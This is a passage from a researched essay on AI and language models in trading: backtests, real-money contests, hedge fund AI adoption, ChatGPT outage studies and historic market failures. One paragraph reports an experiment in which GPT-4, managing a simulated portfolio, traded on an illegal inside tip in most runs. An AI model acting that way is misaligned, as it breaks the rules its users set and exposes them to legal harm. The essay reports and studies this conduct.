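Li and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the agents were recalling history rather than trading. Two periods with the same market return can differ in many other ways, and even the worst-affected agent kept more than a quarter of its return. In a second test, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, and 69–82% of predictions stayed the same. Memory could explain this, but so could a tendency to answer "buy" nearly every time.

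Profits from strategies with no memory have fallen by similar amounts. In a 2016 paper, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published signals for predicting share returns. Average profits were 26% lower after the period covered by the original research and 58% lower after publication. Lucky selection can explain the first fall, but the further decline suggests that investors read the research and traded on it.

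Even a backtest free of memorisation can overstate future profits, because it covers a period when rivals didn't yet have the signal. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found in 2023 that language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less well as use of the models spread. Li's comparison cannot separate this decline from the effect of memorisation. Gao's can do so better, because it compares dates for which one model's recall is good with dates for which it is poor.

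Many backtests also leave out trading costs, which add up quickly when a rule trades often. A rule that trades once a day and gains 0.05% per trade appears to earn about 13% a year. If each trade costs 0.07%, the rule loses about 5% a year. Ren and colleagues cite a review of 164 papers on language models in finance, which found that no single bias, including ignored costs, was discussed in more than 28% of them.

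### Trials on new data

Forward tests, which score models on live events or on events after their training cutoff, have had mixed results. In DeepFund, one of the live trials that Ren and colleagues review, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days. The S&P 500 fell 6.9% in that time, so most investors who held shares throughout also lost money.

*StockBench* (2025) reported better results for the models. Over four months, buying and holding the test's shares returned 0.4%, with a drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 15.2%. Most models did better, several returned more than 2%, and the best limited their drawdowns to 11–14%. But an investor who kept a fifth of the money in cash would have cut the drawdown to about 12% without any forecasting skill. The paper's first version had reported that most models did worse than buying and holding, so the result seems to depend on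 how the researchers set up the test.

A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it trades. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), the models that people rated highest in open-ended conversation were not the best traders. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, where people bet on real events, because it overreacted. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs on five models for two months, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Profits depended more on the design than on the model. This supports what Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said in ThinkAdvisor (2026), that language models need a sophisticated system of software and data around them "to even give them a chance".

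### Alpha Arena's real-money trials

In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price rise or fall with borrowed money. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and technical indicators, but no news, and could open, hold or close a position without human approval.

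After 16 days, four of the six had lost money. The two published sets of results differ for the losing models:

| Model | Result in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* | Result in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
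| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The models as a group lost nearly 30% of their money. The two winners, DeepSeek and Qwen, had both doubled their accounts by 27 October, then lost most of the gain within a week. From that point, DeepSeek's account fell by nearly half and Qwen's by nearly two-fifths. If the contest had closed a week earlier, both would have finished with double their starting money.

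One trade shows how much risk the accounts carried. On 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259 and already held a bet of about $12,400 on the cryptocurrency XRP. Claude then bought $67,000 of bitcoin, more than six times the value of the account. If bitcoin had fallen 3.8%, the exchange would have forcibly closed the position. Claude set the position to close automatically after a 1.5% fall, which would still have lost a tenth of the account. Bitcoin rose 2.8% in under 16 hours, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees.

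Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in US technology shares, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. According to ThinkAdvisor, the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If fees and spreads cost $1 a trade, Qwen would have spent 14% of its starting money on them, and Grok less than 2%.

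### What a few weeks can show

Luck affects returns more than skill does over short periods, because the average return grows in proportion to time, while the typical random variation grows only with the square root of time. The table shows how often a very good strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, would beat cash, assuming that returns follow a bell curve. A worthless strategy would beat cash half the time before costs.

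| Length of trial | Chance that the good strategy beats cash |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 58% |
| 2 months | 66% |
| 4 months | 72% |
| 1 year | 84% |
| 4 years | 98% |

In a two-week contest, the good strategy has only a slightly better than even chance of making a profit. Worthless models can also profit by luck, and if eight of them traded independently, at least one almost certainly would. ThinkAdvisor reports that all 11 public trading contests and benchmarks tracked by the blog Flat Circle had a profitable model, which therefore proves very little. The median model made money in only two of them, which is more informative. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that hold the same shares in the same weeks tend to win or lose together.

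The public record may understate how well AI can trade. Contest agents lack the private data and fast execution of a good hedge fund, and most of the models tested in 2025 are well behind today's best. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on a personal blog that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Published backtests, by contrast, tend to overstate performance, because researchers and vendors have an incentive to publish their best ones. The evidence so far doesn't show that language models can reliably beat the market by themselves, but it doesn't rule out that a few firms have systems that do.

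### Whether the risk comes from the model or the prompt

Two weeks is too short to measure a model's skill, but each model makes thousands of decisions in that time, which is enough to observe its behaviour. In Nof1's trials, Qwen3 consistently took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet that prices would fall. All the models had the same instructions, so these differences must come from the models or from how they responded to the instructions.

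In early runs, the models made many small trades and lost their gains to fees. Nof1 responded by allowing leverage, encouraging fewer but larger positions, and linking the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Claude's $67,000 bitcoin trade roughly followed these instructions, so it isn't evidence that the model is reckless by nature.

Other studies come closer to showing that models take more risk than their users intended. PortBench gave models a risk profile and portfolio rules, and Ren and colleagues report that even models that followed every rule suffered large drawdowns under stress. FINSABER found language-model strategies too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In 2025 Seungpil Lee and colleagues had language models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average, and the models went bankrupt much more often when they could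 choose the size of their bets.

In those studies, the models mostly made poor decisions within their stated limits rather than breaking them. A clearer breach occurred in an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, where GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received an inside tip and traded on it in most runs. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate to nearly zero. Trading on the tip was a legal risk and doesn't show that the model tends to make larger bets.

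To show that a model itself tends to speculate, researchers would need to vary the model and the prompt separately. Suppose one model averages 2 times leverage with a neutral prompt and 4 times with a bold one, while another averages 6 and 12 times. The bold prompt doubles leverage, and switching from the first model to the second triples it. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many wordings, because small changes matter so much, and include prompts with an explicit numerical limit so that they could count how often the models exceed it.

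A stricter test would remove any reason to trade. If researchers generated prices at random and charged a fee for each trade, a profit-seeking model should stay in cash once it had enough data to show no pattern. If it kept borrowing to trade and raised its bets after losses, the prompt would be a poor explanation for its risk-taking. Ouyang and Sui's bubble experiment is weak evidence that prompts may not explain such behavior, since even agents told to focus on fundamental value overpaid, though some may have expected to resell at a higher price.

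### From false confidence to oversized bets

A forecast that contains real information can still cause harm if people misread it. Ren and colleagues describe KalshiBench, which asked leading models about events that took place after their training cutoffs. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made this worse. Only one model did better than quoting how often such events happen.

In Alpha Arena, a model's confidence also set the size of its bets. Claude reported a confidence of 0.72 in the bitcoin trade, which stood to gain $1,840 or lose $1,030. Such a bet makes money on average if it succeeds more than 36% of the time. According to Protos, the six models' win rates over the whole contest were only 25–30%. At 30%, this trade would have lost about $170 on average, though the comparison is rough because other trades had different exits. Nof1 reported during the contest that confidence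 seemed unrelated to performance. In the final standings, the most confident model, Qwen, came first and the least confident, GPT-5, came last, but with only six results from one fortnight, this could easily be chance.

Overconfidence can make even a good forecaster lose money. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on bets that either double the stake or lose it, but its stated confidence is 72%. Under the Kelly criterion, the share of the account to stake on such a bet is twice the probability of winning, minus one, which is 10% at the true accuracy but 44% at the stated confidence. The table shows a $10,000 account over 20 bets, of which the model wins 11, or 55%.

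| Stake on each bet | Account after 11 wins and 9 losses |
|---|---|
| 10% | $11,050 |
| 44% | $2,990 |

Both traders used the same forecasts, but the second lost 70% of the money by trusting the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested how much money real agents lose this way.

A trading firm can reduce the risk from overconfident forecasts by sizing positions according to how often similar forecasts have come true, rather than the model's stated confidence. This requires hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes from the same model and prompt. A saver who has just connected a new model to a brokerage account has none, and may have to rely on the model's own estimate or a seller's best backtest.

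## Trading records: who gains from better prediction, and who speculates more

Trading records show what investors did with their own money, but they rarely show whether an investor had asked a model for advice or would have made the same trade anyway. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare AI users with similar investors who don't use it, or look at what changes when an AI service suddenly fails.

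### A race measured in microseconds

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. When the price of a futures contract on US shares jumps in Chicago, share prices in London will probably follow, and traders with the right equipment know this. For an instant, market makers' quotes in London are out of date. Fast traders race to deal at the old quotes before the market makers can cancel them, a practice economists call latency arbitrage.

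When traders race to act on the same price, ordinary market data show only the winner's trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message data, which also include the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The 2.2 billion messages covered 350 large UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015. The study counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and their messages arrived too close together for the second trader to have been reacting to the first. That window was typically about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

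Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. Random delays inside the exchange's computers caused the later message to win in about 4% of races. Races took up about 0.0001% of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but over a year races add up to about £60 million in the UK and, by a rough extrapolation, $5 billion in share markets worldwide. Market makers recover their losses by widening the spread for everyone. Race profits came to 0.0053% of the value of all other trading. At that rate, a pension fund would pay £530 on a £10 million purchase, and a saver would pay about 5p on a £1,000 purchase.

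Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. An exchange could do this by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and filling them together in an auction, so arriving a microsecond early would gain nothing. The London exchange didn't try this, so the 17% is a theoretical estimate. The estimate ranges from 7% to 42%, depending on whether orders must arrive within 50 microseconds, 3 milliseconds or some time in between to count as part of the same race. A longer window includes slower competitors, but it may also include traders who were responding to something else.

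A very simple program can predict that the London market will follow Chicago's, and language models are far too slow to compete. The study measures what happens when several firms have the same prediction and can compete only on speed. It is probably the best evidence for Hirshleifer's point about wasteful races.

### Which advantages the law allows

| Advantage | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
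| Speed | Renting space beside the exchange's computers | Legal, but EU exchanges must offer it on fair terms |
| Data | Buying satellite counts of cars outside shops | Legal if lawfully collected, but trading on inside information is banned |
| Computing power | Running a larger model than rivals can afford | Legal |
| Skill | Hiring better analysts and engineers | Legal |

The law mainly restricts data. In the United States, it is a crime to trade on important unpublished information that someone has passed on in breach of a duty, such as a sales figure leaked by a finance director. Since 2000, US rules have also barred companies from giving such information to favoured investors first. But a fund that works out the same sales figure from satellite images breaks no rule, even if it makes the same profit at the expense of the same investors. Better prediction makes this distinction more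 important, because a good model can infer from lawful data what traders once needed a tip to learn.

Much of the disagreement about fairness is over whether to judge an advantage by how a trader obtained it or by who loses money because of it. Zsolt Katona and colleagues found that investors who could afford satellite images of US retailers' car parks traded on them profitably, while small investors tended to be on the other side of those trades. Anyone could buy the images, but they were too expensive to make sense for a saver with $5,000 to invest.

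People have similar arguments about speed. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold some clients a survey of US consumer confidence two seconds before its other subscribers received it. It stopped after New York's attorney general intervened. Grossman and Stiglitz's defence of trading profits hardly applies to a two-second lead, though a company can reasonably claim the right to sell its own product as it likes.

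### Hedge funds that adopted AI

Some hedge funds seem to have profited from using a chatbot, though one that anyone can use for little or nothing shouldn't give anybody a lasting edge. Funds don't have to report whether they use AI, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from the funds' quarterly holdings. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked 14 questions, such as whether the company expected its revenue to rise. They then measured how much more of each fund's buying and selling they could explain by adding ChatGPT's answers to five ordinary financial variables, and called the increase the fund's reliance on generative AI.

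After ChatGPT's arrival, funds with high reliance earned more than funds with low reliance. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with risk-adjusted annual returns 2–4 percentage points higher. Before ChatGPT, the same measure had no relation to returns. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that these funds had always been better investors.

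The gains went to large, older and more active hedge funds. Small hedge funds had no significant gains, and results for other asset managers, such as mutual funds, were mixed. Hedge funds that had advertised for AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained about five times as much as other hedge funds from the same increase in reliance. This suggests that profiting from the model requires expensive staff and data, even though the model itself is cheap.

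The measure has two problems. First, a fund whose analysts read the same calls and reached the same conclusions would look like an AI user. Second, adding 14 variables to an equation always improves the fit, even if they are random numbers, and the improvement is largest when there are few trades to explain. On average, 14 random variables would explain about 32% of the remaining variation with 50 trades and about 3% with 500. The average reliance score was 26%, so a high score may partly indicate a fund with few holdings.

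The main tests control for a fund's size, age and turnover, but not for its number of holdings. If concentrated funds happened to do well after 2022, when a few technology companies led the market, their returns would look like a benefit of AI. The same problem weakens the comparison between large and small funds. Small funds probably have fewer holdings, which makes their scores noisier, so a real benefit would be harder to detect. In the study's favour, Sheng and colleagues surveyed 33 of the funds and found that those reporting AI use tended to have higher scores.

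The advantage that some funds gained from AI at first raised trading costs for other investors. In 2022, shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily had wider spreads, a sign that market makers feared better-informed traders. The effect was seven times larger on days when companies announced earnings. By 2024, when nearly 60% of hedge funds appeared to be using generative AI, the spreads were no longer wider. Prices also immediately reacted more fully to earnings news and drifted less afterwards.

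Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that AI-driven hedge funds had an advantage that faded similarly. They identified these funds from the funds' own descriptions of their strategies, in which "AI" mostly means older kinds of machine learning. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017 but have had no detectable advantage since.

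Chen and colleagues also compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same firm ran without AI. The AI funds outperformed their siblings by about 0.35 points a month. Siblings share an owner and usually much of the same staff, so the difference can't arise just because better firms adopt AI. But a firm may use AI in its most promising strategies, or in markets its other funds don't trade.

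The returns of AI-driven funds were also less correlated with each other than those of other funds, averaging 0.021 against 0.124. This suggests that firms that build their own systems are not crowding into the same trades. The finding calls for caution because a draft of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) had reported the opposite. It also has little relevance to savers, who mostly use the same few chatbots.

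### Whether cheap models narrow the gap

Institutions were using machine learning to analyze company calls long before ChatGPT, but the tools were expensive and hard to use. In WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), Xiumin Martin argues that free chatbots are shrinking the information gap between these institutions and some retail investors. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that retail investors' trading profits have improved relative to institutions', which supports her view.

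Other evidence suggests that AI improves everyone's predictions but helps better-equipped people more. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes experiments by Alex Kim and colleagues in which people forecast companies' earnings from either the original transcript of a call or an AI summary suited to their level of knowledge. The summaries improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the rest. If the two groups had started with typical errors of 10% and 15%, their errors would have fallen to 8.2% and 14%, and the gap would have grown from 5 points to nearly 6.

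The gap matters because traders can beat the market only at other traders' expense. A small investor who becomes better informed can still lose more money to professionals who have improved faster.

Results also depend on how people use the tools. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested models' stock recommendations in live markets. When the prompts were simple and conversational, the recommendations were only slightly more accurate than chance. Companies' regulatory filings were a more reliable source for the models than the open web, where claims often conflict. Inexperienced savers are probably the most likely to use simple prompts and the least able to notice a bad answer.

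Small investors may also benefit from AI they never use. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which everyone sees the same public records but only some traders can analyse them thoroughly. Those traders' purchases and sales move the price, and other people can learn from it. As advanced AI spread in one version of the model, the price became about 36% more informative for less capable observers. It became about 13% less informative for the most capable observers, because traders who could forecast well from public records relied less on their own private discoveries.

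In a related simulation with trained neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI fell by 44% as more traders adopted it. This decline would limit any advantage from computing power alone.

Shimao also tested part of the idea on 58,807 quarterly earnings results of US companies. Adding current market information, such as the share price, reduced the forecast error of a simple model by 0.60% and that of a more powerful one by 0.14%. Both reductions fit the theory but are small, and the test doesn't show that AI traders put the extra information into the price. Savers also can't make money from analysis that the price already reflects, though having it in the price does protect them from paying the wrong amount.

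### When ChatGPT stops working

The best evidence on how chatbots affect trading comes from ChatGPT outages, which happen at unpredictable times and usually for reasons unrelated to share prices. If trading changes whenever the service fails, the loss of the service is the likely cause.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Vince Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume fell roughly 10% below its usual level, while Alvin Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports a fall of roughly 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' university. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to interpret news and not to place orders. It was larger for companies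 with fresh news and for those owned by institutions that trade often, and the second result counts against the levelling argument.

A 6% fall doesn't mean that ChatGPT causes 6% of all trading. Some users would have postponed their trades until the service returned, and others could have switched to a rival model.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers a longer interruption to study. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Comparing analysts of the same company removes the effect of company news, but the study did not measure trading.

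*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) focuses on retail investors and uses 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This removes fixed differences between companies and the normal daily pattern of trading.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
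| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Spread actually paid | −4.4% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Company-specific volatility | −12.1% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

Both studies found that price impact and volatility fell during ChatGPT outages. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer informed traders were active, which would mean that ChatGPT normally helps prices reflect news. The other study interprets it as a sign that fewer investors were making the same mistakes at once, which would mean that ChatGPT normally makes markets more fragile. Market makers charge more both when informed traders are active and when many investors make the same mistakes, so price impact alone can't show which interpretation is right.

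A better test is whether price moves last, because they should persist when traders have good information and reverse when traders overreact. Cheng and colleagues report that ChatGPT-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. A study by He found that when ChatGPT was working, prices fell after heavy retail selling and then recovered within a few days, which looks like overreaction. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, although most of the differences were significant only at the 10% level.

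In He's study, buying showed the opposite pattern. When ChatGPT was working, prices rose after heavy retail buying and did not fall back over the next five days. After heavy buying during outages, prices fell within three days. On this evidence, ChatGPT users may sell too hastily but buy fairly well.

The largest estimate in the table, a fall of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility, is the hardest to believe. Retail investors make only a minority of US share trades, so it isn't clear how a 6% fall in their trading could have such a large effect. Institutions that lost ChatGPT at the same time may have contributed, or some of the 21 outages may have fallen on quiet days. Although the study has 1.56 million observations, its effective sample for market-wide effects is closer to the number of outages.

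The effect may also have changed as use spread. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that the gains in market efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. In its theory, early users add information, while later ones mostly add correlated errors. Cheng told Lee that there would "only be one voice in the market" if nearly everyone relied on one tool.

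### From trading apps to chatbots

Small investors traded too much long before AI. In 2000, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean reported that, among more than 66,000 households with accounts at a US broker, those that traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. They later found that individuals tend to buy shares that have caught their attention, such as those in the news or those that have just moved sharply. Attention affects buying more than selling because a buyer has thousands of shares to choose from, while most people sell only what they own.

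Trading apps made such purchases free and almost instant. Barber, Odean and two colleagues found that the shares Robinhood's users bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days. Gregory Eaton and colleagues studied outages at brokers, using the same method as the ChatGPT studies. When Robinhood went down, its users' favourite shares became less volatile and easier to trade, whereas outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effect. The effect of small investors on a market therefore depends on how they choose their trades, and in He's results ChatGPT users look more like Robinhood's users than like traditional brokers' customers.

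In surveys, many small investors say they now consult AI, though the share depends heavily on the question. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. But in a poll of 11,000 people by the broker eToro, reported by Samaa TV, only about 13% were already using AI tools to pick or adjust investments. None of these surveys matched people's answers to their trades.

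Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly than trading records. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 people were given a chatbot, a search engine or no source of information, and were paid according to their investment results. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. The chatbot also strengthened confirmation-seeking, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Entering the market isn't speculation in itself, and it may be wise for a saver who holds only cash. The worrying case is someone who has already decided to borrow money to buy a share whose price is rising fast, and asks a chatbot for reasons to do so.

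The effects of AI-written investment posts may depend more on where they appear than on the use of AI itself. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI content was associated with better price discovery on Seeking Alpha, which screens its articles, but with more noise trading on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum. WallStreetBets users turned to AI when retail buying was already high, however, so the posts may have been a result of speculation as well as a cause.

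### Vibe trading

Fauvrelle and Rohár (2025), in *Preparing for systemic risks in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, warn of "vibe trading". They describe an investor who tells an AI system in ordinary language what they want, then has it carry out the strategy it suggests without properly examining that strategy themselves. Both are economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble.

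Fauvrelle and Rohár argue that models trained on similar data will give many people similar strategies. Small investors used to make their own decisions and place their own orders, which took time and limited how fast a crowd could move. If software does both, thousands of people could trade together without knowing it. Fauvrelle and Rohár compare this to the 2021 rush into GameStop shares but say it would be much faster, though they present no data to support their argument.

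Even a slight similarity would matter. Suppose 100,000 savers each trade $1,000 of the $50 share from the earlier example, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. The typical difference between total buying and total selling depends on the correlation between any two savers' decisions:

| Correlation | Typical imbalance | Price impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 million | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | $10 million | 0.24% |
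| 0.25 | $50 million | 0.53% |

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by comparing two people's accounts, but it makes the imbalance about 30 times larger.

He's data allow a rough check of whether ChatGPT makes small investors trade in the same direction. If it does, the gap between their buying and selling should shrink during ChatGPT outages. The size of the gap did not change significantly, but it fluctuated more. He interprets this as a loss of coordination, though fewer trades would also make the gap fluctuate more.

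Price data give stronger support for vibe trading. A single common factor explained 17% of the variation in share returns in normal periods and 11.4% during ChatGPT outages, so shares moved together more when ChatGPT was available. The data didn't include individual accounts or what people asked ChatGPT, so the link from similar advice to similar trades is an inference.

The outages in these two studies came before brokers let AI agents trade from ordinary accounts. In 2023 and 2024, a person still had to read ChatGPT's answer and place the order, and could reconsider before doing so. The agents that Robinhood and others have offered since 2026 can trade without that pause. Their trading would also be easier to study, because a broker knows which accounts an agent controls and can compare its orders with those that customers place themselves. Brokers have the records to measure how often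 their customers' agents buy and sell together, but a broker that earns more when its customers trade more has little incentive to publish the results.

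## Case records: crashes, faulty models and false claims

Brokers seldom publish their customers' trades, but regulators can demand the records and often publish a detailed account of what went wrong after a large loss. Readers can use these accounts to trace a failure step by step, which they can't do with averages over thousands of investors. Some of the most famous failures of automated trading had little to do with prediction.

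### August 2007: many funds in the same trade

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical model suffered unprecedented losses, although the US market rose from Monday to Wednesday. These funds bought the shares that their models ranked highest and sold short a similar value of those ranked lowest, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. The profit on each dollar invested was small, so many funds borrowed heavily to increase their returns.

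Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that the losses began when at least one large fund of this kind rapidly closed its positions. They thought the sale was probably forced, perhaps because a lender had demanded more cash. To close its positions, such a fund sells its favoured shares and buys back the ones it had shorted. Both trades hurt other funds with similar holdings.

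Suppose a second fund has $100 million of capital, $400 million of favoured shares and $400 million of short positions. If the favoured shares fall 1% and the shorted ones rise 1%, it loses $8 million. Like the leveraged fund in the earlier example, it then has to cut its positions, in this case by $64 million, which pushes those prices further in the same directions.

Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst performers and shorted the best. The last column of the table applies the strategy's returns to a fund that starts with $100 and holds $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for each dollar of capital.

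| Day | Strategy's return without extra borrowing | Fund's capital at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | $95.40 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | $84.60 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | $74.90 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | $92.60 |

A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have ended the week with about $84, and one that sold everything would have stayed at $75. Friday's rebound suggests that the models' valuations of the shares had not suddenly become wrong. The funds lost money because they had borrowed to hold the same positions and could not all exit at once, which can make a crowded trade dangerous even when the forecast behind it is sound.

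In a second study of the episode, with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the start of the trouble to July. They also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after it. Market makers profit when prices bounce back after a burst of buying or selling, but that week prices kept moving in the same direction. Khandani and Lo concluded that market makers had temporarily withdrawn capital from 8 August, when the funds most needed someone to trade with. They traced the most sustained closing of positions to Monday 6 August, between the market's opening and 1 pm.

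The funds' risk models had given little warning. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's finance chief, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, such a move would be unlikely to occur even once in the 5 trillion days since the universe began. More likely, the models had estimated normal price swings from years when rival funds were not all selling.

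This is probably the best real example of shared prediction destabilising a market, though much of the account is inferred. Khandani and Lo used simulations and hedge funds' reported returns, without the funds' trading records, and nobody has publicly established which fund sold first.

### 6 May 2010: a program that followed volume

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. Their staff released their findings that September, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They described this sequence, in New York time:

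1. At 2:32 pm, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. Some buyers sold shares at the same time to balance their risk, and so the fall spread to the share market.
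3. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. By 2:45:28, buyers' orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.
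5. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The selling program's designers had in effect assumed that a busy market can absorb large orders. High-frequency traders accounted for 49% of volume in those 14 seconds, so total volume was about 55,000 contracts, and under the 9% rule the program would sell another 5,000 in response. Yet the high-frequency traders had bought only a net 200 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

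In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers by how often the accounts traded and how few contracts they held. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other long-term investors would buy.

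The researchers also measured how each group's buying and selling normally moved with prices. The slower market makers' pattern changed during the crash, while the high-frequency traders' did not. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further, but this fit their usual pattern of buying just before prices rose and selling just before they fell.

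The two accounts agree on most facts but suggest different lessons. The regulators put more weight on one badly designed selling program, while Kirilenko and colleagues put more on the limit to how much risk fast traders will take at any time, which implies that another very large order could have caused something similar. The accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of this research. Kirilenko's team do not claim that high-frequency trading caused the price moves, because prices and holdings affect each other.

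In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the May 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Prediction was a secondary factor in the crash. The selling program made no forecasts, but the high-frequency traders were good at predicting prices over the next few seconds, which gave them a reason to sell as the market fell.

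### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million in 2012 because of an error in its order router. The router split customers' orders into pieces and sent them to exchanges, but made no forecasts. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

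In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code in place. The function used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had received all the shares requested. In 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

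On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders with no counter to stop it once they were filled.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so new orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost roughly 7% of the combined total.

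Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some investors received worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others received better ones.

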